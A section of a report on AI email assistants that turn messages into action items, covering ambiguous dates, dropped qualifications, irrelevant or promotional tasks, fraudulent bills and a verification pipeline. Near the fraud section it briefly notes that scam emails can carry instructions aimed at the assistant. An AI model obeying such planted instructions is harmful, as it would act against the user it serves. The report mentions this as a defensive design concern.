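The calendar scores partly reflect faults in the test. Some tasks needed tools that the models did not have, and the software dropped fractions of an hour from calendar entries. Singh and colleagues also ran each model only once. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

All of these tests specify what the model has to look for. *AutoBuddy* (2026) describes a test closer to the work of a proactive assistant, in which nobody gives the model a task. The requests are scattered across emails, chats, meetings and documents, and the model has to identify the ones the user is responsible for.

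### Later messages and the flight that never moved

People change their minds by email, so the model has to identify which statement is current. *Convomem Benchmark* (2025) includes a simple case in which the first message sets a product launch for 15 March, the second moves it to 1 April because of supply problems, and the third brings it forward to 20 March. A model that used either of the earlier dates would write an outdated action item.

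A model can miss the newest statement even when it is in the text the model is given. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 100 questions about facts that had changed, such as who heads a company. The text supplied with every question contained the current fact, but the model still answered some of them with the obsolete one. The text did not come from email. The problem may be harder there because a message like "Could we make it the 20th?" is only a proposal until somebody agrees.

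Assistants can also confuse past and future. In SlashGear's *I Tried Gemini For My Email. Here's Why I Don't Trust It*, the reviewer asked Gemini for "the most recent Calendar entry" after three meetings in the second week of January. Gemini reported no events, apparently because it had looked for future ones.

The opposite error is to see a change where there was none. emailexpert's *Your Inbox Shouldn’t Hallucinate Flight Changes* describes a case from Gmail. Andrew Bonar, the company's co-founder, opened a booking email and found that Gmail's AI had placed an itinerary card above it, with airport codes, a flight path and these times:

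| | In red | Struck through |
|---|---|---|
| Departure | 1:15 PM | 3:20 PM |
| Arrival | 2:40 PM | 6:40 PM |

Bonar took this to mean, as most travellers would, that the airline had moved his flight forward by about two hours. The airline had changed nothing, and the struck-through times belonged to the return flight in the same email.

Every time on the card was a real time from the booking. The error lay in how the card related them, and it could have arisen like this:

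1. The email gives 1:15 PM as the departure time of the outbound flight and 3:20 PM as that of the return flight. Both facts are correct.
2. The software keeps the times but loses track of which flight each belongs to. It now has two departure times for what looks like one flight.
3. A flight can't leave at two different times, so the model looks for an explanation. A schedule change is a common one.
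4. The card shows one time as new and strikes out the other as old.

Only Google could confirm this sequence, but it explains how two correct facts can produce a false claim. The line through "3:20 PM" implies that one time replaced the other, and nothing in the email supports that. A program that only searched the email for each time on the card would find all four and pass the card as correct. To catch the error, it would also have to look for a passage that announces a change.

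The card gave the flight time as 25 minutes, apparently because of a time zone error. By local times, the outbound flight took 1 hour 25 minutes and the return 3 hours 20 minutes. If the airports are one hour apart in time zone, the flights take about 2 hours 25 minutes and 2 hours 20 minutes, which fits a return trip on the same route. Subtracting the hour from the outbound flight instead of adding it gives exactly 25 minutes. Swapping the airports would cause this error, and Bonar also noticed that the card had assigned some airports and times wrongly.

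According to Bonar, the times in red were the true outbound times, so he could have followed the card and still caught his outbound flight. But he had already begun to check whether the airline owed him compensation and had looked up the weather for a possible cause. An assistant working from the same card might have given him an action item to claim compensation. If the card had struck out the outbound times instead, he might have missed the flight.

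### "By next Friday, unless Ana has sent them"

A short message can leave the date, the person and the condition open all at once. In this invented example, Helen rents a workshop in a building that Priya Shah manages. On Thursday 3 December 2026, Priya writes to Helen and two other tenants, Ben Okoro and Ana Ruiz:

> Please send me the electricity figures by next Friday, unless Ana has sent them.

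| Element | Possible readings | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Friday 4 December, the first Friday after the message, or Friday 11 December, the Friday of the following week | Another date in the thread, or a question to Priya |
| Person | Each tenant sends their own figures, or one of them sends a set for the whole building | Whether the tenants share a meter |
| Condition | Ana had already sent the figures when Priya wrote, or she may still send them before the deadline | An email from Ana to Priya, or a question to Ana |

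The three elements affect one another. If Ana can settle the matter for everyone, there is probably one set of figures for the whole building, and Helen doesn't need to read a meter of her own. A person who knows the building would see this, but a model that reads the message sentence by sentence and gives each phrase its most common meaning might miss it.

An assistant that ignores all this might write "Send Priya the electricity figures by Friday 11 December". The item looks clear and professional, but it has chosen one of two dates, given Helen a job that belongs to any of three people, and dropped the condition that may already have cancelled it. A better item would be:

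> On 3 December, Priya Shah asked you, Ben and Ana to send the electricity figures by "next Friday" (4 or 11 December), unless Ana already had. I didn't find the figures in any of your emails from Ana. You could ask Ana today whether she has sent them.

This version gives both dates. If the assistant also sets a reminder, it should choose the earlier one, because asking Ana unnecessarily on the 3rd does less harm than getting the figures a week late. "In your mail" is important because Ana may have written only to Priya, and Helen wouldn't have that email. "You could" makes it clear to Helen that the assistant, not Priya, is suggesting she ask Ana.

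The assistant can also get the date wrong by counting from the day it reads a message instead of the day the message was written. If it reads Priya's message on Monday 7 December, "next Friday" may become 18 December, which Priya can't have meant. Forwarded messages have the same problem. If someone writes an email on Monday and Ben forwards it on Thursday, "tomorrow" in that email still means Tuesday.

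The assistant also has to work out who "Ana" is. The address line makes her easy to identify in this message, but Helen may also have a client named Ana. The problem is worse in speech, where there are no addresses. *OSynth* (2026), a test of meeting-summary software, describes a case in which a man named Devon Ashby was responsible for a task. One version of the software gave him a different wrong first name in each of two meetings two days apart. A version that had the workspace's list of names and a sample of his voice identified him correctly both times. An email assistant can compare a first name with the address line and the user's contacts, and ask the user when two people match.

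### How "may be eligible" becomes "you have a settlement"

A model can turn a possibility into a fact just by leaving words out. Class-action notices are a good example, because they depend on careful qualifications. A class action is a lawsuit that one or a few people bring on behalf of a larger group. If the two sides agree on a payment, an administrator writes to everybody who might belong to the group. Helen receives this invented notice:

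> You may be eligible for a payment from a proposed settlement if you bought a Brightwell kettle between 1 March 2022 and 30 June 2024. To request a payment, submit a claim form by 29 January 2027.

Her assistant writes "You have a settlement to claim by 29 January 2027".

| Words in the notice | Words in the item | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "may be eligible" | "have" | A possibility becomes a fact |
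| "if you bought a Brightwell kettle between …" | (none) | The condition that decides whether Helen qualifies disappears |
| "proposed settlement" | "settlement" | An agreement that may still fall through looks final |
| "submit a claim form" | "to claim" | The action survives in vague form |
| "by 29 January 2027" | "by 29 January 2027" | The date survives unchanged |

The item implies that Helen belongs to the group and is owed money, when she may never have owned a Brightwell kettle. Because it doesn't mention a lawsuit by other people, she may even wonder whether it refers to a dispute of her own. It counts as distorted rather than fabricated because it is based on a real notice and has the correct date, but a user who has never heard of the case would probably call it made up.

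The closest measurement of this kind of error comes from a study of software agents that pass work to one another. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examined the notes that two small models wrote about the state of a job for whoever continued it, and checked them for permissions and restrictions that the original record did not support.

| Model | Notes with an unsupported restriction | Notes with an unsupported permission |
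|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13 of 1,044 (1.2%) | 1 of 1,044 (0.1%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26 of 1,094 (2.4%) | 14 of 1,094 (1.3%) |

In an earlier round of the study, eight of the nine unsupported permissions either extended approval to delete one record to other records, or described pending requests as approved. Turning "pending" into "approved" is the same kind of error as turning a proposed settlement into a settlement. The percentages are minimums, because only notes flagged by a simple program were read in full. They don't transfer to email, where the wording is more varied, but they suggest that such errors can be rare enough to go unnoticed in a short product trial.

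A sound item for Helen keeps the qualifications:

> According to a notice, you may qualify for a payment from a proposed settlement if you bought a Brightwell kettle between March 2022 and June 2024. Claims close on 29 January 2027. I found no receipt for a Brightwell kettle in your mail.

If the assistant found a receipt dated within that period, it could write that Helen probably qualifies. A missing receipt is only weak evidence that she doesn't, since she may have paid in a shop. The wording also leaves open whether the notice is genuine, which matters because fraudsters send similar ones.

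### Separate fields, dates from code, and wording that keeps the doubt

A developer can make these errors easier to catch by having the model fill in separate fields before it writes a sentence. For the two invented messages, the fields might look like this:

| Field | Priya's message | Settlement notice |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | Request | Offer |
| Who may need to act | Helen, Ben or Ana | Helen, if she qualifies |
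| Action | Send Priya the electricity figures | Submit a claim form |
| Date in the sender's words | "by next Friday" | "by 29 January 2027" |
| Date of the message | Thursday 3 December 2026 | Not needed for this date |
| Computed date | 4 or 11 December 2026 | 29 January 2027 |
| Condition | "unless Ana has sent them" | "if you bought a Brightwell kettle …" |
| Words of doubt | None | "may be eligible", "proposed" |
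| Later change | None found | None found |

The choice of fields matters because information without a field tends to be lost. *Jagarin* (2026), a design for a personal assistant on a phone, records each obligation in fields for the other party, the deadline, the best time to act, a reference number, the value at stake and whether the matter can be escalated. These fields work well for an ordinary bill, but none of them records a condition or how certain the obligation is, so the settlement notice could be entered without the words "may be eligible". A flight booking would need a field for the leg each time belongs to, and a separate field for a schedule change, which the software fills only if the airline announces one. emailexpert asks for much the same, with itinerary details copied from the email instead of generated.

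In *Who Fails Where?*, the model that did so well on dates got only 77.3% of category fields and 80.0% of text fields right. Those fields required it to understand negation and infer what the doctor meant. The wrong entries were as well formed as the right ones, so a reader who sees only "Condition: none" can't tell whether the message has no condition or the model overlooked it.

Fields also need to allow "unknown" as an answer, just as a briefing needs to allow an empty list. *Convomem Benchmark* includes questions that show why, such as which software supplier a user chose when the user was still considering three. The right answer is that the user hasn't chosen yet, but a required "supplier" field wouldn't allow that answer.

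The model should not compute dates itself. It can copy the sender's words and leave the calculation to ordinary code, which does it the same way every time. For "next Friday", number the days of the week from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, and let *w* be the day of the message. The two readings are then:

- the first Friday after the message, which is (4 − *w*) mod 7 days later, or 7 days later if the result is 0
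- the Friday of the following week, which is 11 − *w* days later

Priya wrote on a Thursday, so *w* is 3 and the code returns 1 and 8 days, which give 4 and 11 December. For messages sent on a Friday, Saturday or Sunday, both rules give the same date, so the assistant doesn't need to mention any doubt. For messages sent from Monday to Thursday, the two dates are a week apart, and the assistant can show both unless something else in the thread makes clear which one the sender meant.

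Fixed rules work for common phrases, but people also write "the Tuesday after we get back". In *A Semantic Parsing Framework for End-to-End Time Normalization*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe a more flexible method, in which the model translates such a phrase into a short program that computes the date. The model still has to understand the phrase, but a developer can check its interpretation more easily from the program than from a date alone.

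Code can only compute from what the model gives it. If the model picks Tom Hale's filing day instead of the day he needs the form, the code will return 20 November and will not flag the error. Not every real message will fit a prepared scheme, either. When Laufer and colleagues tried their scheme on 20 real medical notes, only 19 of the 48 follow-up items fitted. The items that did not fit included changes of medication, appointments with no stated procedure and conditional instructions.

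The software should also give the model today's date so that it can check whether a deadline has passed. Without it, the model may get the date wrong. Laptop Mag's *Google’s AI push overshadowed by an awkward date error* (2025) describes an AI summary in Google Search that told a user in 2025 that the year was 2024. Google was already working on a fix, but an email assistant that made the same error could treat an expired offer as current.

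Last, the finished sentence has to keep any doubt recorded in the fields. A simple program can help by searching the relevant passage for words such as "may", "if", "unless" and "proposed", and sending the item back for rewriting if the item has no equivalent. The search will raise some false alarms, because "may" is also a month and a polite way of asking. Qualifications also make items longer, and users may stop reading the items if every one has a qualification, so it makes sense to mention a doubt only when it could change what the user does.

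Showing the sender's own words beside the computed date takes little space and lets the user correct a mistake. Gmail similarly lets users edit the date when it suggests a reminder for a task with a due date, according to Google's *Catch up on email threads with AI Overview conversation summaries*. That suggestion appears at the top of the thread, where the user can easily check the original message. A morning briefing is separate from the message, so "next Friday" in quotation marks may be the only sign that the date needs checking.

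## Deciding which requests deserve the user's attention

An assistant can read a message correctly and still produce a faulty action item. Helen Marsh's briefing gave the web host's discount and deadline accurately, but nothing in her mail showed whether she wanted the offer.

### Facts that the mailbox does not contain

Marketing is one of several situations in which the deciding fact lies outside the mail. The examples in this table are invented.

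| Situation | What the mail contains | What it doesn't contain |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing urgency | The web host asks Helen to renew by Friday | Whether she wants the offer |
| A matter settled by phone or in person | Carla Benn asks for a quote, and nobody answers | Helen rang Carla and gave her the price |
| A task already planned | Tom Hale asks for the VAT form by Tuesday | Helen has set aside Monday evening for it in a paper diary |
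| Somebody else's job | Priya Shah asks Helen and Ben Okoro to get a broken lock repaired | The two agreed in the corridor that Ben would do it |

Marketing is hard to filter out because senders word a discount deadline much like a real one. When Google demonstrated Gmail's AI Inbox in January 2026, the software listed buying plane tickets as an urgent to-do because the user could otherwise miss a "FareLock" price, according to BGR's *Google Unveils Ambitious Gmail Overhaul, And It's All About AI*. A traveller who had settled on the flight would welcome the reminder. But the airline could send the same email to somebody who was only comparing fares, and the software would then present the airline's deadline as something that person had to meet.

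The other three situations start from a real request, and an assistant can sometimes find evidence of what happened next. If Priya had written to Ben and only copied Helen in, the address line would suggest that the job was Ben's. Helen's calendar may show the time she reserved for the VAT form. Her phone's call log would show that she spoke to Carla for six minutes, but not whether they discussed the quote. However, each extra source gives the assistant access to more of Helen's life, and none would include a conversation in a corridor.

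When the assistant can't check the facts, it can at least limit its report to what it found. For example, "I found no email answering Carla's request for a quote" is true even if Helen has already given Carla the price by phone. This wording makes an irrelevant item less harmful, but Helen may still find it annoying because it is still irrelevant.

### How AI Inbox selects its to-dos

AI Inbox is one large mail provider's approach to the problem. After the pilot, Google began offering it in May 2026 to subscribers of its cheaper AI plans in the United States (Kim, 2026, *New ways to create and get things done in Google Workspace*). In October it reached paying business customers, again only in the United States and in English, according to Mehta (2026, *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails*).

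AI Inbox excludes some messages before it ranks any. Google's help page *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox* says the feature uses only messages in Gmail's Primary tab. It leaves out spam and anything the user has archived, deleted, muted or snoozed, and it does not support attachments or encrypted emails. According to Google's *6 Gmail AI features to help save you time*, Gmail sorts messages into tabs with a mixture of machine learning and rules, and users can drag a misplaced message to the right tab. If Gmail files a school's payment request under Promotions, AI Inbox won't list it.

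The software then has to estimate what matters to the user. Google's January announcement, *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, lists several signals: whom the user emails often, who is in their contacts, and what relationships the software can infer from the messages. Peters's *Google is taking over your Gmail inbox with AI* adds which messages the user answers fastest. According to Android Authority's *Gmail will soon help you make sense of your messy inbox, Inbox-style* (2026), Google also treats reading, archiving or deleting an email as a sign that the user has already looked at the task.

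These signals are reasonable, but each can mislead. A solicitor writing for the first time is not a frequent contact, even if the message is important. People may answer a friend's question about lunch within a minute and leave a tax letter for a week, so reply speed partly reflects how easy a message is to answer. Someone who has read a bill may not have paid it. The announcement does not give the weight of each signal, so outsiders can't tell how often one of them decides the result.

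The finished page has two parts. "Suggested to-dos" lists the items that need action, with the task in bold and a link to the source. "Topics to catch up on" summarises matters such as a trip or a purchase. This division lets the software report that a parcel is on its way without adding a false task. Helen's leaflets from Northgate Print belonged under "Topics to catch up on".

Google has since filled some of the gaps in the information available to AI Inbox. In January, AI Inbox could use a calendar invitation that arrived by email but could not open the user's calendar. Mehta reports that updates released around May let it draw on other Google apps such as Calendar. The May release also let users mark a task as done or dismiss an unhelpful suggestion. Before that, as Peters pointed out, Gmail could not detect that a user had phoned somebody instead of writing.

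A "done" button works only if the user presses it, and a dismissal alone is ambiguous. Helen might dismiss the hosting offer because she never wants such offers, the broken lock because Ben is dealing with it, and the VAT form because she has planned it for Monday. A good assistant would then show fewer offers from the web host, drop the lock, and hide the VAT form until Tuesday morning in case she forgets. Separate buttons for "not interested", "not mine" and "remind me later" would let her give the reason, but they would add clutter to the screen.

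Accuracy tests won't find most of these errors. *Google's guru of Gmail says there are 3 different types of AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Google relies heavily on test cases to keep generated text grounded in factual data, according to Blake Barnes, who leads the Gmail product. An item about the hosting discount is fully grounded in the web host's email, so it would pass. To discover that it is irrelevant, a tester has to ask Helen or write down in advance what a fictional user wants.

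### What users report

*Google’s AI Inbox could be a glimpse of Gmail’s future*, one of the first reviews of the feature, describes suggestions that did not need the user's attention at the time. Peters tested AI Inbox for The Verge in January 2026, on a personal account with six emails in the inbox. It suggested that he and his wife send a tax engagement letter to their accountant. They did have to send it, but not that day, and they had already planned when to do it. It also listed potty training for their toddler as a topic to catch up on, although the couple were discussing it at home.

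Peters had archived both conversations, as he does with any email once he has decided what to do about it. According to Google's later help page, AI Inbox filters out archived messages, which suggests that Google changed the rule or that the early version did not apply it properly. Peters had used a test version for less than a day, and he warned that the public release might differ. Even a reliable archive filter would suit only people with his habits, because anyone who archives mail just to clear the screen could lose real tasks.

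Brady Snyder, whose email habits are the opposite of Peters's, reviewed AI Inbox more favourably in Android Authority's *I thought I’d hate Gmail’s new AI Inbox, but it’s surprisingly great* (2026). He describes inboxes holding more than 100,000 emails. AI Inbox drew his attention to a warning from his apartment complex about unauthorised parking, in an email with the subject line "A new post has been added to the wall". He gets dozens of similar notices every month and thinks he might well have ignored this one. The feature was worth more to him than to Peters because he was more likely to miss things without it.

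Snyder also found AI Inbox inconsistent after a few weeks' use. Some days its lists were nearly empty, and he suspected that it filtered out too much. Sometimes he and his partner received the same email, but AI Inbox highlighted it for only one of them. That could be a fault, or it could be correct if only one of them had to act. An outsider can't tell which without knowing how the couple divide their chores, and the software needs the same information to highlight the right emails for each of them.

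Other complaints are about overload rather than empty lists like Snyder's. In *I believe in AI. But my AI assistant gave me more work* (Fortune, 2026), Schwartz, who runs a publishing company, writes that she found 156 items on her daily to-do list. Some covered work already under way, some overlapped, and some were reminders about other reminders. She noticed that each item could sound reasonable on its own. Siegler, writing in November, had the opposite experience with Muse, dots and Duet. Before he had them, he probably spent more time managing his email than answering it, and he cleared his inbox each day largely by snoozing messages. Muse now also flags the replies he is waiting for before he can get on with something else, though he never explicitly asked it to.

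These are individual accounts, and they conflict less than they seem to. Siegler uses the agents for a fairly narrow task, finding the emails he must see or answer. Schwartz's list covered manuscripts, projects and follow-ups as well as email, and she describes how a request for help grows into a plan, the plan into a checklist, and the checklist into more checklists. Her 156 items are therefore weak evidence of how well software picks tasks out of email, but they illustrate how an assistant can overwhelm the user with items without making any of them up.

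*Why Can't AI Empty My Inbox?* quotes another favourable account, from someone who returned from a four-day trip to an inbox managed by an email tool called Cora and found 24 new emails, all relevant. That is a precision of 100% for the messages shown, but the recall is unknown, as it is in Siegler's report.

Schwartz's remedy is to limit the work she assigns to her assistant to about 25 meaningful entries on a weekday, with real deadlines exempt. She groups related tasks under one entry and gives anything that depends on another person's answer a "waiting" status. The exemption for deadlines matters because a limit can hide a real task on a busy day. According to Peters, AI Inbox launched with no limit on the number of to-dos.

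### Why most flagged messages can be false alarms

Because few emails contain real tasks, even an accurate assistant can fill a briefing with false action items. Suppose 5 of 120 messages contain a task for the user, and an assistant finds 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average, it would flag about five messages that contain a task and six that don't.

| | Messages | Flagged by the assistant |
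|---|---|---|
| With a real task | 5 | 4.75 |
| Without one | 115 | 5.75 |
| Total | 120 | 10.5 |

On average, 4.75 of the 10.5 items are correct, a precision of about 45%. More than half are faulty because 5% of a large number can exceed 95% of a small one. Twenty such inboxes would produce 95 correct items and 115 faulty ones.

In general, let *b* be the share of messages that contain a task (the base rate), *r* the share of those that the assistant finds, and *f* the share of the others that it wrongly flags. Then

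precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The 95% and 5% are assumptions, not measurements of any product, but the low base rate is realistic. Fast Company's *Gmail's new inbox is the ultimate gateway drug to AI* cites Yahoo's finding that an average person gets dozens of emails a day and acts on fewer than five. Changing one assumption at a time shows where improvement helps.

| Change to the example | Correct items | Faulty items | Precision |
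|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 5.75 | 45% |
| The assistant finds every task | 5 | 5.75 | 47% |
| It wrongly flags 1% of the other messages instead of 5% | 4.75 | 1.15 | 81% |
| A filter first removes 80 messages without tasks | 4.75 | 1.75 | 73% |
| The same filter also removes one real task | 3.8 | 1.75 | 68% |
| None of the 120 messages contains a task | 0 | 6 | 0% |

Cutting false alarms improves precision much more than finding the last few tasks does. To reach 90% precision, the assistant could wrongly flag at most about one in 218 of the messages without tasks. A filter such as Gmail's Primary tab can also help, although the table probably overstates the benefit. The advertisements it removes may be ones the model would have rejected anyway, in which case the model will wrongly flag more than 5% of the harder messages that remain.

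The last row shows the quiet day. The assistant is just as accurate as before, but everything it reports is wrong. A user who judges it on a Sunday may form a much worse opinion of it than one who judges it on a Monday.

A test can overstate an assistant's precision if tasks are more common in the test messages than in a real inbox. On a test of 100 messages with tasks and 100 without, an assistant that flags 95 of the first group and 5 of the second has a precision of 95%. A buyer who sees that figure should ask what share of the test messages contained a task.

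### When an item is worth showing

A precision of 45% may still be acceptable if false alarms are cheap. The rule for when a model should answer a test question applies to action items too, with a benefit *B* for a correct item in place of the single point and a cost *C* for a faulty one in place of the penalty. If *p* is the probability that an item is right, the assistant should show it when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

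An item that passes this test as a line in a list can still fail it as an alert that interrupts the user. The penalties here are again only illustrative. The last column applies them to the 4.75 correct and 5.75 faulty items from the example.

| Form | *B* | *C* | Show if *p* is above | Total value of the flagged items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry in a list | 10 | 2 | 17% | +36 |
| Interrupting alert | 10 | 15 | 60% | −38.75 |

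The mostly faulty briefing does more good than harm as a list, but the user would be better off without it if the items arrived as a series of alerts. An assistant can improve on both formats by estimating *p* for each item, because an average of 45% may combine items that are almost certain with others that are little better than guesses.

The 60% threshold compares an alert with silence. If the assistant could put the item in the list instead, and the user would read it in time, the list would give the same benefit with less disruption, so an alert would never be justified. An alert makes sense when the list would come too late. If the dental surgery writes at nine that it can see Helen at eleven, tomorrow's briefing won't help her, so the choice is between an alert and silence.

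#### Horvitz's scheduling assistant

This way of deciding goes back to *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), in which Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz described LookOut, an assistant for the email and calendar program Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want the calendar or a new appointment. Depending on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the appointment.

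Horvitz did not use *B* and *C*. He gave a value, or utility, to each of four outcomes, depending on whether the assistant acts (*A*) or doesn't (¬*A*) and whether the user has the goal in question (*G*) or doesn't (¬*G*). Acting is the better choice when its expected utility is higher:

*p* · *u*(*A*,*G*) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*A*,¬*G*) > *p* · *u*(¬*A*,*G*) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(¬*A*,¬*G*)

*B* is what the user gains from a wanted action, *u*(*A*,*G*) − *u*(¬*A*,*G*). *C* is what the user loses from an unwanted action, *u*(¬*A*,¬*G*) − *u*(*A*,¬*G*). With these substitutions, the inequality becomes *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, as above. Horvitz explains that setting the two sides equal gives the threshold, which he calls *p\**, but he doesn't print the short formula.

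His *p* is the probability that the user wants help, but an inbox assistant also needs the probability that it has understood the message. Suppose it estimates a 90% chance that it has read Tom Hale's request correctly and, assuming it has, a 60% chance that Helen needs a reminder now. The probability that the item is both correct and needed now is 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%, which is enough to list it but not to interrupt her. A developer who uses only the 90% figure will interrupt people with accurate reminders they don't need.

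The threshold also depends on the user's situation. Horvitz says that unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and that a missed chance to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry. In the example, if the harm from an interruption while Helen is lettering a shopfront is 30 instead of 15, the threshold for an alert rises from 60% to 75%. If the matter is urgent enough that a correct alert is worth 30 instead of 10, and the harm stays at 15, the threshold falls to 33%.

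Asking the user is a third option between silence and action. It usually helps less than doing the right thing at once but does less harm than doing the wrong thing, so Horvitz derives two thresholds, one for asking and a higher one for acting. Suppose that a brief question ("Do you still need to book the van?") is worth 8 if the matter is real and −3 if it isn't, while a full alert is still worth 10 or −15. The assistant should stay silent below 27%, ask between 27% and 86%, and send the alert only above 86%, compared with 60% when silence was the only alternative.

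LookOut also had ways to make a wrong guess less disruptive. If it could not identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user choose. In manual mode, it could show a small red check mark when it would otherwise have acted, and the user could look or carry on working. Horvitz measured several users and found that they wanted more time with a long message before they accepted help, so the program waited longer for long messages. An inbox assistant could hold back a reminder until Helen has finished reading, or write "Tom Hale has asked for something to do with your VAT return" when it is unsure what he wants.

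The formula's reliability depends on the numbers put into it. Horvitz first trained LookOut's estimates on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Relevant messages are rarer in ordinary mail, so a program trained on such an even mix tends to overestimate how likely a message is to be relevant unless its developer corrects for the difference. In the 120-message example, an estimate of 95% from an even mix corresponds to a true probability of 45%. LookOut continued to learn from what each user did, which could reduce the error over time.

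*B* and *C* are even harder to estimate because nobody can observe them directly. LookOut came with default values but let users change them or set the two thresholds themselves. The values also vary from one item to the next, because the tenth false alarm in a week does far more harm than the first if it makes Helen give up on the briefing. Judging each item separately can therefore produce a list like Schwartz's, which is too long to use even though every entry passes the test.

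### Promotions that look like tasks

Assistants that choose what people read also give senders a reason to write for the assistant. Dana McKay, an associate dean at RMIT's School of Computing Technologies, told Information Age that many people will ignore whatever AI Inbox does not highlight. She expects this to encourage people to write for AI rather than for each other. A shop that wants to appear among the to-dos might change its subject line from "Autumn sale" to "Action required: confirm your reward by midnight", which has a verb, an object and a deadline, as a real task would.

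The assistant can judge a request by what happens if the user does nothing. If Helen ignores Tom Hale's email, he won't have the signed form when he comes to file her VAT return. If she ignores the web host, her site keeps running until August 2027, though she may lose a 15% discount. The words "by Friday" and "action required" matter little in this comparison. The assistant could list offers under a separate heading or omit them, unless the user has shown an interest. It still has to be careful with emails that combine an offer with a necessary task, such as one that advertises a better plan and mentions halfway down that the card on file has expired.

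### Mail that is itself false

Fraudulent mail is more dangerous because the assistant can mislead the user by quoting it accurately. In this invented example, a fraudster emails Helen on Monday 16 November and signs the message "Northgate Print". The email asks her to pay £186 for the leaflets into a new bank account by Friday 20 November. Her assistant tells her to "Pay Northgate Print £186 by Friday 20 November".

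A check against the message would find that the name, amount and date match. In this report's terms, the item is irrelevant because it repeats the request accurately but Helen owes nothing, though "irrelevant" understates an error that could cost her £186. Spam filters stop many such emails but not all, and ranking by urgency can make the rest more harmful. Google wants AI Inbox to put high-stakes items, like a bill due tomorrow, at the top of the list, and a false bill with the same features could be placed there too.

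Software can add its own false assurance to a scam message, as happened in a case from New Zealand. Consumer NZ's *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit* describes an email warning the writer's partner of malware called FluBot on an Android device. When the writer searched for the sender's address on Google, an AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results, described it as "a legitimate sender address for security alerts from Google" and advised taking appropriate action. Google's media contact later confirmed that the address had no connection to the company.

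The AI Overview was part of Google Search, not an inbox assistant, and had no access to the partner's mailbox. But an inbox assistant could make the same mistake in a single sentence. The sender claimed to be Google and the AI Overview confirmed it, so the writer had two apparently separate sources in agreement. The writer would have had good reason to follow the email's instructions if the service's reputation for mistakes had not raised doubts. Google replied that most AI Overviews are helpful and factual, and that when its features misinterpret web content, it uses those cases to improve them.

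An item should therefore keep what the sender claims apart from what the software has checked and what the assistant suggests. For the false bill, the three parts might look like this:

| Part of the item | Wording |
|---|---|
| The sender's claim | An email signed "Northgate Print" asks you to pay £186 into a new bank account by Friday 20 November. |
| What the software checked | It came from a different address than Northgate's message of 11 November. I found no earlier bill. |
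| The assistant's suggestion | Ring Northgate before you pay, on a number you already had. |

The assistant should not write "Northgate Print has sent you a bill" merely because the name on the email matches. It would be merging the first two parts and treating the sender's identity as confirmed. Mail providers can check whether a message came from a server approved by the owner of its domain (the part of the address after the @). This catches some forgeries, but a fraudster can pass the same check by registering a similar-looking domain, or by stealing Northgate's password and sending the email from its real account. Because the assistant's search for fraud is limited, it should not turn "I found no sign of fraud" into "this email is genuine".

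If a correct reminder to pay has a value of 10 and a payment to a fraudster does 200 in harm, the threshold formula requires the assistant to be more than 95% sure before it tells Helen to pay. It can suggest that she check the bill with far less certainty, because a needless phone call takes only a few minutes. It shouldn't hide every doubtful bill, since suppliers do change their banks and some of those bills are real. Fraudulent mail can also contain instructions aimed at the assistant, so there should be limits on what it may do.

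Sean Lyons of Netsafe, a New Zealand online safety organisation, advises people to check with the person or company directly, through a different channel from the one that brought the message. Consumer NZ did roughly this by searching the web, but the search result was wrong. The channel matters just as much when an inbox assistant offers a button for making the check. If the action item copies the phone number from the false bill, Helen will ring the fraudster, who will confirm the new account.

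## Checking each item against the mail before showing it

After the assistant writes an action item, the software can compare it with the mail before the user sees it. This check could have stopped Helen Marsh's false bill from Northgate Print and exposed her wrong VAT deadline. It works best as a series of tests that starts with ordinary code, because code takes little compute and makes different mistakes from a language model.

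### The tests in order

Every item needs a message identifier, which is the mail provider's code for one email, and a source passage the model copied word for word from that email. The software drops any item that lacks either. Some items need two passages, for example when one email arranges a meeting and another moves it. An item about something absent, such as "Anna has not replied", has no source passage, so it needs a record of the search instead.

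Code then looks for the passage in the email. If it finds an exact match, the model did not invent the words. The code should ignore line breaks and the difference between curly and straight apostrophes, or it will reject good items. It should also reject very short passages such as "Friday", which appears in two of Helen's six messages and can't support an item by itself. It should record whether the passage comes from the new part of the email or from an older message quoted underneath, which someone else may have written weeks earlier. A developer can avoid copying errors by having the software number every sentence before the model reads it. The model then cites "message 1, sentence 2", and the code fills in the words.

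Next, the code looks for each of the item's names, amounts and dates in the email's text and address lines. It also accepts a date that it has computed from a phrase such as "next Friday". A mismatch is only a warning, because a supplier may write "two hundred pounds" where the item has "£200". *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a fact-checking program with a rule that compares numbers. In the cases it decided, the rule caught 29 unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 107 supported ones.

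A separate model call then checks whether the email supports the whole item, which code cannot judge. This checker receives the item and the full email, but not the conversation in which the assistant wrote the item. It should answer a question about each part of the item. For the VAT item, it would check whether Tom Hale asks for something, whether that is a signed form, and whether he needs it by 20 November. If any answer is "no", the item fails. The checker should also answer whether the email contains a condition or a doubt that the item leaves out.

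A well-supported item may still be out of date, so the software searches the thread, the sender's other messages and Helen's sent mail for anything newer. A model then has to check whether any newer message settles, cancels or changes the matter.

The software can then show the item, withhold it, or flag it by showing it with the sender's own words and a note of what doesn't fit. The pseudocode below, an outline of a program in plain words, withholds an item for poor support only if the passage is missing or if the code and the checker both object.

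```
CHECK(item)
  message = fetch(item.message_id)
  if message does not exist:                      WITHHOLD
  if item.passage is not in message:              WITHHOLD

  code_ok  = names, amounts and dates match message
  model_ok = checker finds every part supported, nothing vital left out
  if not code_ok and not model_ok:                WITHHOLD

  later = newer messages (thread, sender, sent mail)
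  if one of them settles, cancels or changes it:  WITHHOLD

  if code_ok and model_ok and search was complete: SHOW
  otherwise:                                       FLAG
```

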